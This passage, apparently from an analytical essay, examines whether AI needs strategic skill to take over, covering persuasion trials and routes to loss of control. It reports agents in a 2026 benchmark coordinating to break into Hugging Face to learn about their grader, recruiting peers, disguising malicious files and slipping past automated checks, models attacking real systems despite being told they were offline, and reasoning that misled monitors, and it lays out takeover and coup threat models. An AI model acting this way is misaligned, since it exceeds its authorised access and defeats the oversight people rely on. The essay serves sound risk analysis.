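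The trial's evidence that GPT-4 is good at exploiting personal data is weaker than first reported. In September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* for a calculation error, which changed the p-value for the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data from 0.04 to 0.07, so the difference could plausibly be chance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

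Comparisons between AI and human persuaders are fairer when money is at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz and paid human persuaders for steering them towards a particular answer, right or wrong. When the assigned answer was wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got people to choose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the paid humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, but those Claude was trying to mislead got 55% right, which cost them money.

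Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the toughest comparison so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analysed 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human debaters chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

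| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations, but didn't significantly improve their results.

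The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. So in this format, AI is about as persuasive as elite debaters when held to their length and speed, and its advantage without those limits probably comes from how much it can write. This should not be very reassuring to someone worried about takeover, because a real AI would not have to keep to those limits.

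### Can developers train persuasion?

A rating after a short chat is a much better training signal than the housing vote, because a program can compute the change in rating by subtraction and the result arrives within minutes. Even talking to one person at a time, an AI could complete 38,400 nine-minute conversations in the campaign's eight months.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 of the conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. The AI then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. At £12 an hour, paying participants for those 56,283 conversations would cost only about £100,000.

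| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for pretraining | 1.6 |
| Giving the AI information about the person | 0.4 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3, which could be chance |
| Choosing open models' replies with the reward model | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |

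The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to the leading companies' models, perhaps because the drafts it chose from were too similar. The reward model only selected replies, so training the models to write better ones might achieve more.

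Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Developers can limit the damage, at least while a model follows instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories, but that instructing it to give only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote them.

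RL can also train persuasion directly. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, reported that it made even small models significantly more persuasive in environments built from records of human persuasion. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, used a simulated listener to deal with credit assignment. After each message, they asked the listener three hidden yes-or-no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal. Its belief B is the average of its probability of answering yes minus its probability of answering no. The reward for a message is

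(B after − B before)/2,

so a message that moves B from −0.2 to 0.2 earns 0.2. The final decision carries a separate reward, because otherwise a model could keep the listener happy without ever asking for anything. A trained model with 4 billion parameters won full agreement in 52.5% of test scenarios. The figure was 35.8% for the best version trained without the hidden questions and 25.8% for the best untrained model. But Liu and colleagues tested it only on AI listeners, and nobody can read a real person's probabilities after every sentence.

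The second step of the argument is therefore wrong about short persuasive conversations, which developers can score and use to train models. But this training may not teach a model to understand people. In the 2025 trials, personal information about the listener hardly helped, and techniques that appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than telling the AI to be persuasive. Producing many relevant facts quickly is close to what AI could already do well.

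### From opinions to actions

A takeover would require changing what people do as well as what they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI ask participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. They counted people as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

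Instructions to provide facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A mixture of techniques raised it by 23.7 points. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was only 0.05, but with so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

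The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already agreed. An AI looking for human helpers might therefore get more help by recruiting people who already sympathise with it than by trying to change opponents' minds.

In the trial against professional canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21p. This is an impressive result for the AI, but persuading someone to give away an extra 21p is very different from persuading them to risk their job.

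These effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Officials, coalitions and trust

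Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. If the 58 members who do not yet favour the housing bill responded like these participants, the AI would win over about 28 of them and human persuaders would win over 14 to 20. The bill needs only nine, so human persuaders could pass it too. But legislators must be harder to persuade than the participants were, or sponsors could pass almost any bill by having a short conversation with each opponent. Legislators have usually heard the arguments before, and they answer to parties, donors and voters.

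In experiments before recent elections, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a conversation of about six minutes still moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100. A warning is therefore not full protection, but an official guarding a password or a weapon would also have training, rules and colleagues to consult.

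Researchers can't ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves, so they test choices with small stakes. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about policy, investments and health with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The AI was clearly better than cards that argued for one side at changing people's choices between two invented investment funds, but its results on invented health supplements were mixed. Telling it to use tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear raised the share of its policy messages that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more persuasive on policy. These results do not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading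 people to act against their own interests.

A single conversation also cannot test whether an AI can keep someone's trust. In the quiz with paid persuaders, Claude's lead over humans started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. People became less likely to follow its advice after they confidently rejected one of its wrong answers. Similarly, an official who knows a subject well might stop listening to an AI after catching it in one lie.

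People are easier to mislead when they can't check the advice they get. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions, one after another, with an AI. An AI that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 21% of the time if they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they didn't. Slow feedback makes strategy hard to train, and it also makes bad strategic advice hard to catch. The housing bill's sponsors, for example, would not learn for months whether their adviser had been right.

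Trials have barely begun to follow the same people over long periods. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying how trust changes, collected from 770 Italian adults who talked to AI in four rounds. None of the trials covered here asked an AI to build a coalition, which would require making compatible promises to many people who want different things and tell each other what they were promised.

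### Talking to everyone at once

The trials partly support Barak and Edelman's doubt that greater intelligence helps much with social manipulation, since each tenfold increase in computing power adds less than two points. But an AI can have an advantage without being superhumanly persuasive, because it can talk to everyone individually at once. A 14-minute conversation with each of a district's 60,000 voters would take one canvasser 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work, while enough copies of an AI could finish in an evening.

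Most voters would not agree to talk to the AI. If 2% did (a made-up figure) and the AI moved them as much as it moved the paid participants, average opinion across the district would shift by about 0.26 points at first and 0.04 points some months later. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that. An AI that people already used as their everyday assistant could get them talking much more easily, since hundreds of millions of people choose to talk to chatbots every week. But rival campaigns could use AI the same way, and a coordinated effort on that scale would be hard to hide.

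Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world, and treats this as a test of whether progress on checkable tasks spreads to vaguer ones. The contrast fits the argument that training helps most with checkable tasks, since a rating after a chat is easier to check than influence over a whole campaign. But the lack of visible effects is only weak evidence that AI can't persuade people in the real world, because few people would notice a shift of a fraction of a point. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI probably doesn't beat professionals outside the lab, but stresses that its persuasive ability is much harder to measure than its skill at mathematics or hacking.

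### Match the outcome to the influence

An assessor reading one of these studies should first write down what influence a particular takeover plan would require, then check whether the study measured anything close to it.

| Influence the plan needs | Closest outcome in a trial | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A public that is more willing to give AI authority | Opinions after one chat and up to ten months later | Opponents would argue back |
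| Small favours from sympathisers | Petition signatures and donations of up to £1 | The favours might be illegal or risky |
| An official who breaks a rule | Wrong answers in a paid quiz | The official could lose a career and can ask colleagues |
| Allies who stay loyal for months | None | Allies would compare promises and see the results |

A 13-point shift in opinion among paid volunteers is good evidence about the first row, but says very little about the last two.

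## Ways to lose control of AI that need little strategy

People might lose control of an AI even if it is bad at strategy and at holding a coalition together. The AI might hack past its controls while pursuing a high score, acquire long-term goals from training on short tasks, or do safety research that only looks sound. People might also gradually give up their influence to AI, or an ambitious leader might supply the strategy that the AI lacks. The first step of the argument overlooks these possibilities because it treats a takeover as a contest with people, which an AI could win only if it were at least as good a strategist as the best human groups.

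### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did instead, using about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents left for each other.

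About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many may have had impossible tasks, because 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets may not be breakable through the intended flaw. One stuck agent found that it could leave messages in a shared service that agents used to install software. Within hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. Eventually about 1,200 of them sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

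They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic grader worked. They had already found a way to compute the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the grader would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers, but METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

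OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to beat, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already computed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the effort did not raise their scores. The agents also showed poor judgment in smaller ways. A leading agent hoped that Hugging Face might host the software it was supposed to attack, but Hugging Face did not. Others confidently predicted system resets that never came, and one gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. These agents still broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network, which is strong evidence that technical skill can defeat real controls without good strategy.

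### Organising copies and avoiding people

The agents did have to organise each other. One with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. A recruiter told one agent that it had nothing to lose and could "save hundreds" of others. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then carried on when a peer posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

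These are examples of delegation and persuasion, but the other agents were unusually easy to persuade. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, with similar tasks and the same goal of beating the grader, and OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings. Even so, some agents refused to take part. Legislators have rival interests and remember past dealings, so an AI that can organise its own copies may still be unable to get a housing bill passed.

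The agents had to persuade very few people. A few got access to private datasets by asking for it, and some attached innocent-sounding descriptions to malicious files. But when one agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. METR found that agents often tried to fool automated checks but very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. They also never told a person what was going on, and METR's search found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

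This route is most likely to fail through detection, because people who notice in time can cut off the agents' access. People at OpenAI noticed several signs without understanding them. One team saw message-board activity in late May, while the research model was still in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and the agents soon set up a new board. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

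OpenAI has a system that monitors models' written reasoning but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. These agents made little effort to avoid human attention. Agents that tried to hide would be harder to catch, but hiding for months from people looking for them would take some of the strategic skill that these agents lacked.

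People regained control, so the incident was not a full loss of control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites policy researcher Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The agents mostly fit the first description. When one lost access to systems it had been using, it guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

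### From chasing scores to taking over

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, sees the incident as probable score-seeking and argues that this could lead to takeover without any hidden plan:

1. Training rewards whatever scores well, and the model learns to pursue scores even where that conflicts with its instructions.
2. As the model gets better at hacking, it can break through more of the barriers between it and a high score.
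3. At some level of ability, its most reliable way to secure a high score is to disempower the people who could lower it.
4. If it finds society's defences as weak as Hugging Face's, it breaks through them with as little hesitation.

Redwood Research considers score-seeking somewhat less dangerous than scheming, in which an AI hides its aims during training so that it can act on them later. A score-seeker has less reason to avoid being caught after the task is over or to sabotage future safety work. It would also have to be somewhat more capable than a schemer to pose a direct risk of takeover.

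A reader of the essay replied that the incident shows extreme pursuit of a goal during one hacking test and does not "demonstrate a durable drive for power". The claim that the agents were seeking a high score is itself an inference about their motives, and the later steps are coherent, but the incident does not establish them. The test was also unusual because OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses for released models. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, warns against claiming too much. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case the incident would not show that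 such training fails.

The argument only needs a model that will use power when power helps its score, so it holds even if the evidence doesn't show a drive for power. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI had presumably never rewarded a model for breaking into another company, so the agents seem to have carried a habit of cheating into a new kind of situation. That situation may have been more like their training than it appears. OpenAI found that during a training run behind the research model, attempts to find hidden files and probe network settings became more common, and that training then reinforced them.

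Time is a bigger obstacle to this route. If OpenAI scores a task after five days and a takeover would take months, a pure score-seeker has no reason to start one. Agents partly got round this limit by using the message board. The agent that founded it passed its notes to a successor with a bigger budget, and others gave up their own chances in order to produce information that only later agents could use. The group's projects outlasted individual agents, but only by days.

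Much of the original argument still applies to the last step on the list, keeping humanity disempowered. Breaking into a company takes hours or days, but this step means dealing with governments that know they are under attack and can unplug computers. A model with no strategic skill might succeed at first and then be defeated. The incident therefore does more to weaken the claim that AI needs strategy to escape its controls than the claim that it needs strategy to take over.

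### Reckless without a plan

Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents, published in September 2026, describes simpler cases, in which four Claude models attacked real outside systems during a total of seven runs of hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In each run, a single copy of a model worked for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

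In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning them from midway through the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

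A model's biased reasoning can defeat a safeguard even if the model has no skill at deception. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they too accepted its repeated statements that nothing was real. Reasoning that misleads a model can apparently also mislead its monitor, even if the model doesn't consider what the monitor believes. Other safeguards did better, including live monitors that block dangerous actions. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

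Recklessness alone seems unlikely to lead to takeover, because a reckless model keeps working on its exercise and doesn't hide what it has done. Such a model could still do serious damage, and it would be more dangerous with wider access and a more ambitious task.

### How short tasks could teach long-term goals

Barak and Edelman thought that developers could avoid much of the danger by training AI only on short tasks. In discussion with them, Christiano described two ways such training could produce long-term goals anyway. Both could affect an AI that was worse than people at long-range reasoning.

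One way to lose control begins with tampering. Suppose the online shop from earlier uses an AI to fix its software and rewards it when few customers complain in the first hour after a change. The AI can earn the reward by fixing the bug that charges people twice or by making complaints disappear. Months later, the shop's owners hear from angry customers, label the old episodes as failures and train the AI on them. It may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover even months later. In the second case, the owners have accidentally given it a long-term goal, one that depends on events far beyond the first hour.

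Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the tendencies competing in training are crude tampering, 5% are honest work and 5% are tampering that is never detected. Each round of correction cuts the weight of crude tampering by a fifth and leaves the other two unchanged. After 20 rounds, crude tampering makes up about 9% of the total, while honest work and undetected tampering make up about 45% each. The owners see much less tampering, but correction has not made honest work any more likely than undetected tampering. Honest work might be easier to learn than undetected tampering, which would improve the odds.

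In 2022, Christiano gave, as a wild guess, a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods. One reader objected that companies would notice an AI tampering with their measurements because, unlike polluters, they would suffer much of the harm themselves. Another replied that companies could easily make visible failures go away by punishing them in training, and compared this to the overuse of antibiotics. Christiano expected companies to adopt a good technical solution if one were fairly easy. Otherwise, he expected strong pressure to train away whatever failures they could see.

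The other mechanism needs no tampering. Suppose an AI develops a long-term goal during training and understands that developers would change it if it performed poorly. It then has a reason to do well at every short task so that its goal survives. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason, while only a narrow range of short-term goals would lead to equally good results. Rewarding good results therefore cannot distinguish an AI that wants to do the task from one that is waiting to pursue a different goal. This reasoning is simple enough for an AI that could never run an eight-month campaign.

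Both mechanisms explain why an AI might want to take over, but not whether it could succeed. An AI with long-term goals and poor judgment might reveal its intentions too early or act when it has no chance of success. But it might not need a clever plan once AI does most of the world's work and policing, as Christiano feared. The least certain part of this scenario is that the AI would have to behave well until then in every test people set. Developers could stage apparent opportunities to misbehave, although a capable AI may recognise some of them as tests.

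### Research that only looks good

AI companies are already giving more of their research to AI, including some research on whether the next AI will be safe. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research scientist who also worked on METR's investigation, warned in April 2026 about AI whose work looks successful when it is not. Wen and colleagues showed in a small-scale experiment that training on human approval can produce such work.

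Suppose a company asks AI to find out whether its next model is safe. The AI produces hundreds of experiments and a confident summary. Staff can check only a few of the experiments, so they ask another AI to review the rest. The second AI reports no problems, and the company gives the next model more access and more of the research to do. Redwood Research compares the result to a Potemkin village, a false front that hides the real conditions. Redwood adds that the company might feel forced to continue even if it distrusted the work, because people alone could not solve the safety problems fast enough.

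Small flaws add up. If a company's decision depends on 20 separate findings and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The findings might support each other, so one mistake does little harm, but they might also share a mistake, especially if copies of the same model produced them all.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack ran into the same difficulty. The investigators had six days and more material than they could read, so they spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI analysts. These were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and sometimes failed to highlight the most important findings. One analyst missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An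 agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysts were lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

AI's lag in judgment makes this route more dangerous. An AI with superhuman coding ability but poor research taste, like that of the models in the *TASTE* study, can run thousands of impressive experiments on the wrong question. It can mislead people without a plan, as long as it can write work that reviewers accept. Bad research is not itself a takeover, but it lets people build and trust a later AI that might take over, and that AI may have the strategic skill the earlier one lacks.

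An AI's research is hard to check independently. Researchers can plant known flaws in a model and see whether the AI finds them, or repeat a random sample of its experiments by hand. These checks work well when someone already knows the answer, but less well for the most important question, which is how a more capable model will behave when it has a real chance to seize power.

### Losing influence without a takeover plan

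In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes also reinforce each other, since companies that run on AI can use their wealth to shape the laws that might restrain them.

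The housing bill shows how this could happen through sensible choices. One member of the legislature hires an AI adviser because it predicts votes better than her staff. Other members lose to her and hire their own. After a few years the advisers work out most deals among themselves, and a member who overrules her adviser usually regrets it. All 99 members still vote, but few of them could explain what they are voting for. If the advisers' aims differ slightly from the voters', nobody is well placed to notice, because a law's effects take years to appear and other AI systems write the studies of them.

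For this route, AI has to replace people across most of the economy, including in management, sales and politics, but no AI has to outwit the best human groups. If AI excelled only at mathematics and code, people would still do a lot of the work and would therefore have a lot of leverage. So a lag in strategic and social skill would slow this route down, at least until AI reached an ordinary professional standard. AI has already reached that standard in forecasting and is well past it in short persuasive conversations.

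People would have years to react, and for much of that time they would keep their votes, their property and their legal right to switch systems off. They could also ask AI to warn them. However, each company, party or country that holds back on using AI may lose to rivals that don't, so recognising the problem might not be enough to solve it. This route is plausible, but it depends on people failing to cooperate over a long period, which is much harder to predict than whether AI can hack a server.

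### People who supply the strategy

An AI also needs less strategic skill if it works for someone who already has it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners failed to seize power in Moscow partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose soldiers, analysts and officials were AI systems would face fewer refusals.

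The Forethought researchers identify three dangers. The head of a state or company could openly deploy AI loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train that loyalty into systems that many others will use. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design or planning. In all three cases, the leader supplies the authority, contacts and sense of timing, and the AI replaces people who might have refused to help.

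People and AI already divide the work of hacking in this way. The reader who criticised Redwood Research's essay cites a campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude into attacking roughly 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. A coup would be far more complicated, but an AI that could not plan a coup might still carry out much of it.

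The plotters are most exposed before their AI is in place. They have to train or acquire it while engineers, auditors and rival officials can still object, and it has to control enough real force to matter. Inspecting models for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities would make the plot harder to carry out.

A successful coup is not strictly an AI takeover, because it leaves a person in charge. It could become one if the new ruler depended on AI for security and could no longer tell whether it was obeying. Even if that never happened, most people would have lost control of AI to a ruler they could not remove. Weak strategic skill in AI would not rule out this danger.

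### What each route demands

These routes show that the first step of the argument does not hold for every loss of control. It is more plausible when an AI acts alone, starts with little power and has to defeat people who know what it is doing. The table lists what the AI itself would need on each route.

| Route | Technical skill | Strategic skill | Social skill | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
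| Score-seeking | Expert or superhuman hacking | Little to break in, much more to stay hidden or keep power | Organising copies of itself | Monitoring that catches the agents early |
| Long-term goals from short tasks | Enough to tamper with measurements | Enough to see that bad behaviour has consequences, and more to choose when to act | Little before it acts | Having to pass every test until then |
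| Research that only looks good | High | None, and poor judgment makes the research worse | Writing that reviewers accept | Independent checks of the results |
| Gradual disempowerment | Professional level in most jobs | Professional level, with no plan to gain power | Professional level | People acting together while they still have leverage |
| AI-enabled coup | Hacking, surveillance and control of weapons | Little, because people supply it | Little, because people supply it | Getting a loyal AI past engineers and auditors |

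## Whether speed and many copies make up for ordinary judgment

Numbers might let AI systems take over without great strategic skill. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Cold Takes. He sets aside whether AI systems would want to take over and asks what would happen if they tried together. He argues that they would not need superhuman cunning if each could do whatever a remote worker can.

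Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year (10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years). That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions.

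People could try to switch off the servers the copies run on. Karnofsky expects the copies to prepare for this by using persuasion, payment or threats to get human allies to rent servers for them, or by faking signs of normal work on a company's own machines. He expects most copies to behave well until they see a chance to act together, as people do before a revolution.

This argument does not fully apply while AI's judgment lags, because Karnofsky assumes that AI matches people at planning too, and his scenario requires patience, discretion and a sense of timing. But matching an ordinary person at planning takes much less skill than matching the best human groups, which the five-step argument says a takeover would require.

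In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three ways for a mind to surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines so many lesser minds that the whole far outperforms any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people, as people think better than other animals. Karnofsky's scenario is mainly collective, since it depends on how fast the copies multiply and not on how fast each one thinks.

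Barak and Edelman compare speed to a faster processor and collective superintelligence to many processors working in parallel. They also point out that enough very simple machines can together carry out any computation a complex machine can. If strategy worked the same way, enough ordinary thinkers could replace a brilliant one. But they might take far too long, and someone would have to know how to divide up the work.

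### Thinking faster than events

Thinking faster does not make legislators meet sooner. If a plan spends a share w of its time waiting for people or events, thinking s times faster speeds it up by a factor of

1/(w + (1 − w)/s).

| Plan | Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up from thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a computer network | 1% | 50 times |
| A plan that partly depends on other people | 30% | 3.3 times |
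| Advising the housing bill's sponsors | 96.5% | 1.04 times |

The first two shares are made up, and the third assumes 200 hours of work over eight months. If 30% of a plan's time is spent waiting, even an infinitely fast thinker could speed it up at most 3.33 times. The same thinker would finish the housing campaign about eight days sooner.

Speed can also improve the plan itself. A fast adviser could compare a hundred versions of an offer overnight, or have a reply to a scandal ready before the other side finished its first meeting. These are real advantages, but they depend on the adviser's ability to tell which version is best.

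Speed is more dangerous in hacking than in plans that involve a lot of waiting. At 50 times the usual speed, an attack that would take people ten days takes less than five hours, so defenders who check their logs once a day might not notice it until it was over. An AI that thinks quickly but has ordinary judgment would therefore do best with plans that involve little waiting, and most of those are technical.

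### A thousand copies of the same adviser

Suppose that n copies of a model each estimate how many members will vote for the housing bill. Each estimate has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n². This simplifies to

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the copies' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero, and averaging a thousand copies cuts the variance a thousandfold. If ρ is 0.5, averaging them cuts the variance only to 0.5005σ², about the same as averaging two independent advisers. In general, the average of n copies is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent advisers, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. If one copy is typically wrong by six votes, the average of a thousand copies with ρ = 0.5 is typically wrong by 4.2, while the average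 of ten equally inaccurate but independent advisers is typically wrong by only 1.9.

Researchers have measured this correlation on several tasks.

| Models | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one small open model | Rough numerical estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
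| Ten judges built from five small open models | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that people can answer only roughly. Copies of a model tended to miss by a similar amount in the same direction on each question. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, but would have reduced it by 74–79% if the copies' errors had cancelled out. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within a team of copies but hardly any of the shared error.

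The forecasting figure probably overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models on 568 questions and defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome. An event that surprises every forecaster therefore raises the correlation between their errors, even if they reasoned separately. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters, though they may have answered easier or harder questions. At 0.2, ten people are equivalent to 3.6 independent advisers, which is more than any number of copies with a correlation of 0.5.

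Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. This may be partly because good models fail mainly on the hardest questions, but it is a reason to doubt that committees of models will become more independent as the models improve.

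Still, combining different models can help. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from each. The best combination used four models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but leaving it out reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts were the least like the others'. An AI planning a takeover could also consult another company's model, but that model might report it.

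### When someone can recognise a good attempt

Besides averaging, copies can try different things and keep whatever works, as the AI agents at Anthropic did when they looked for ways to reduce failures in small models. Hacking suits this approach too, because attackers know when they have gotten into a system.

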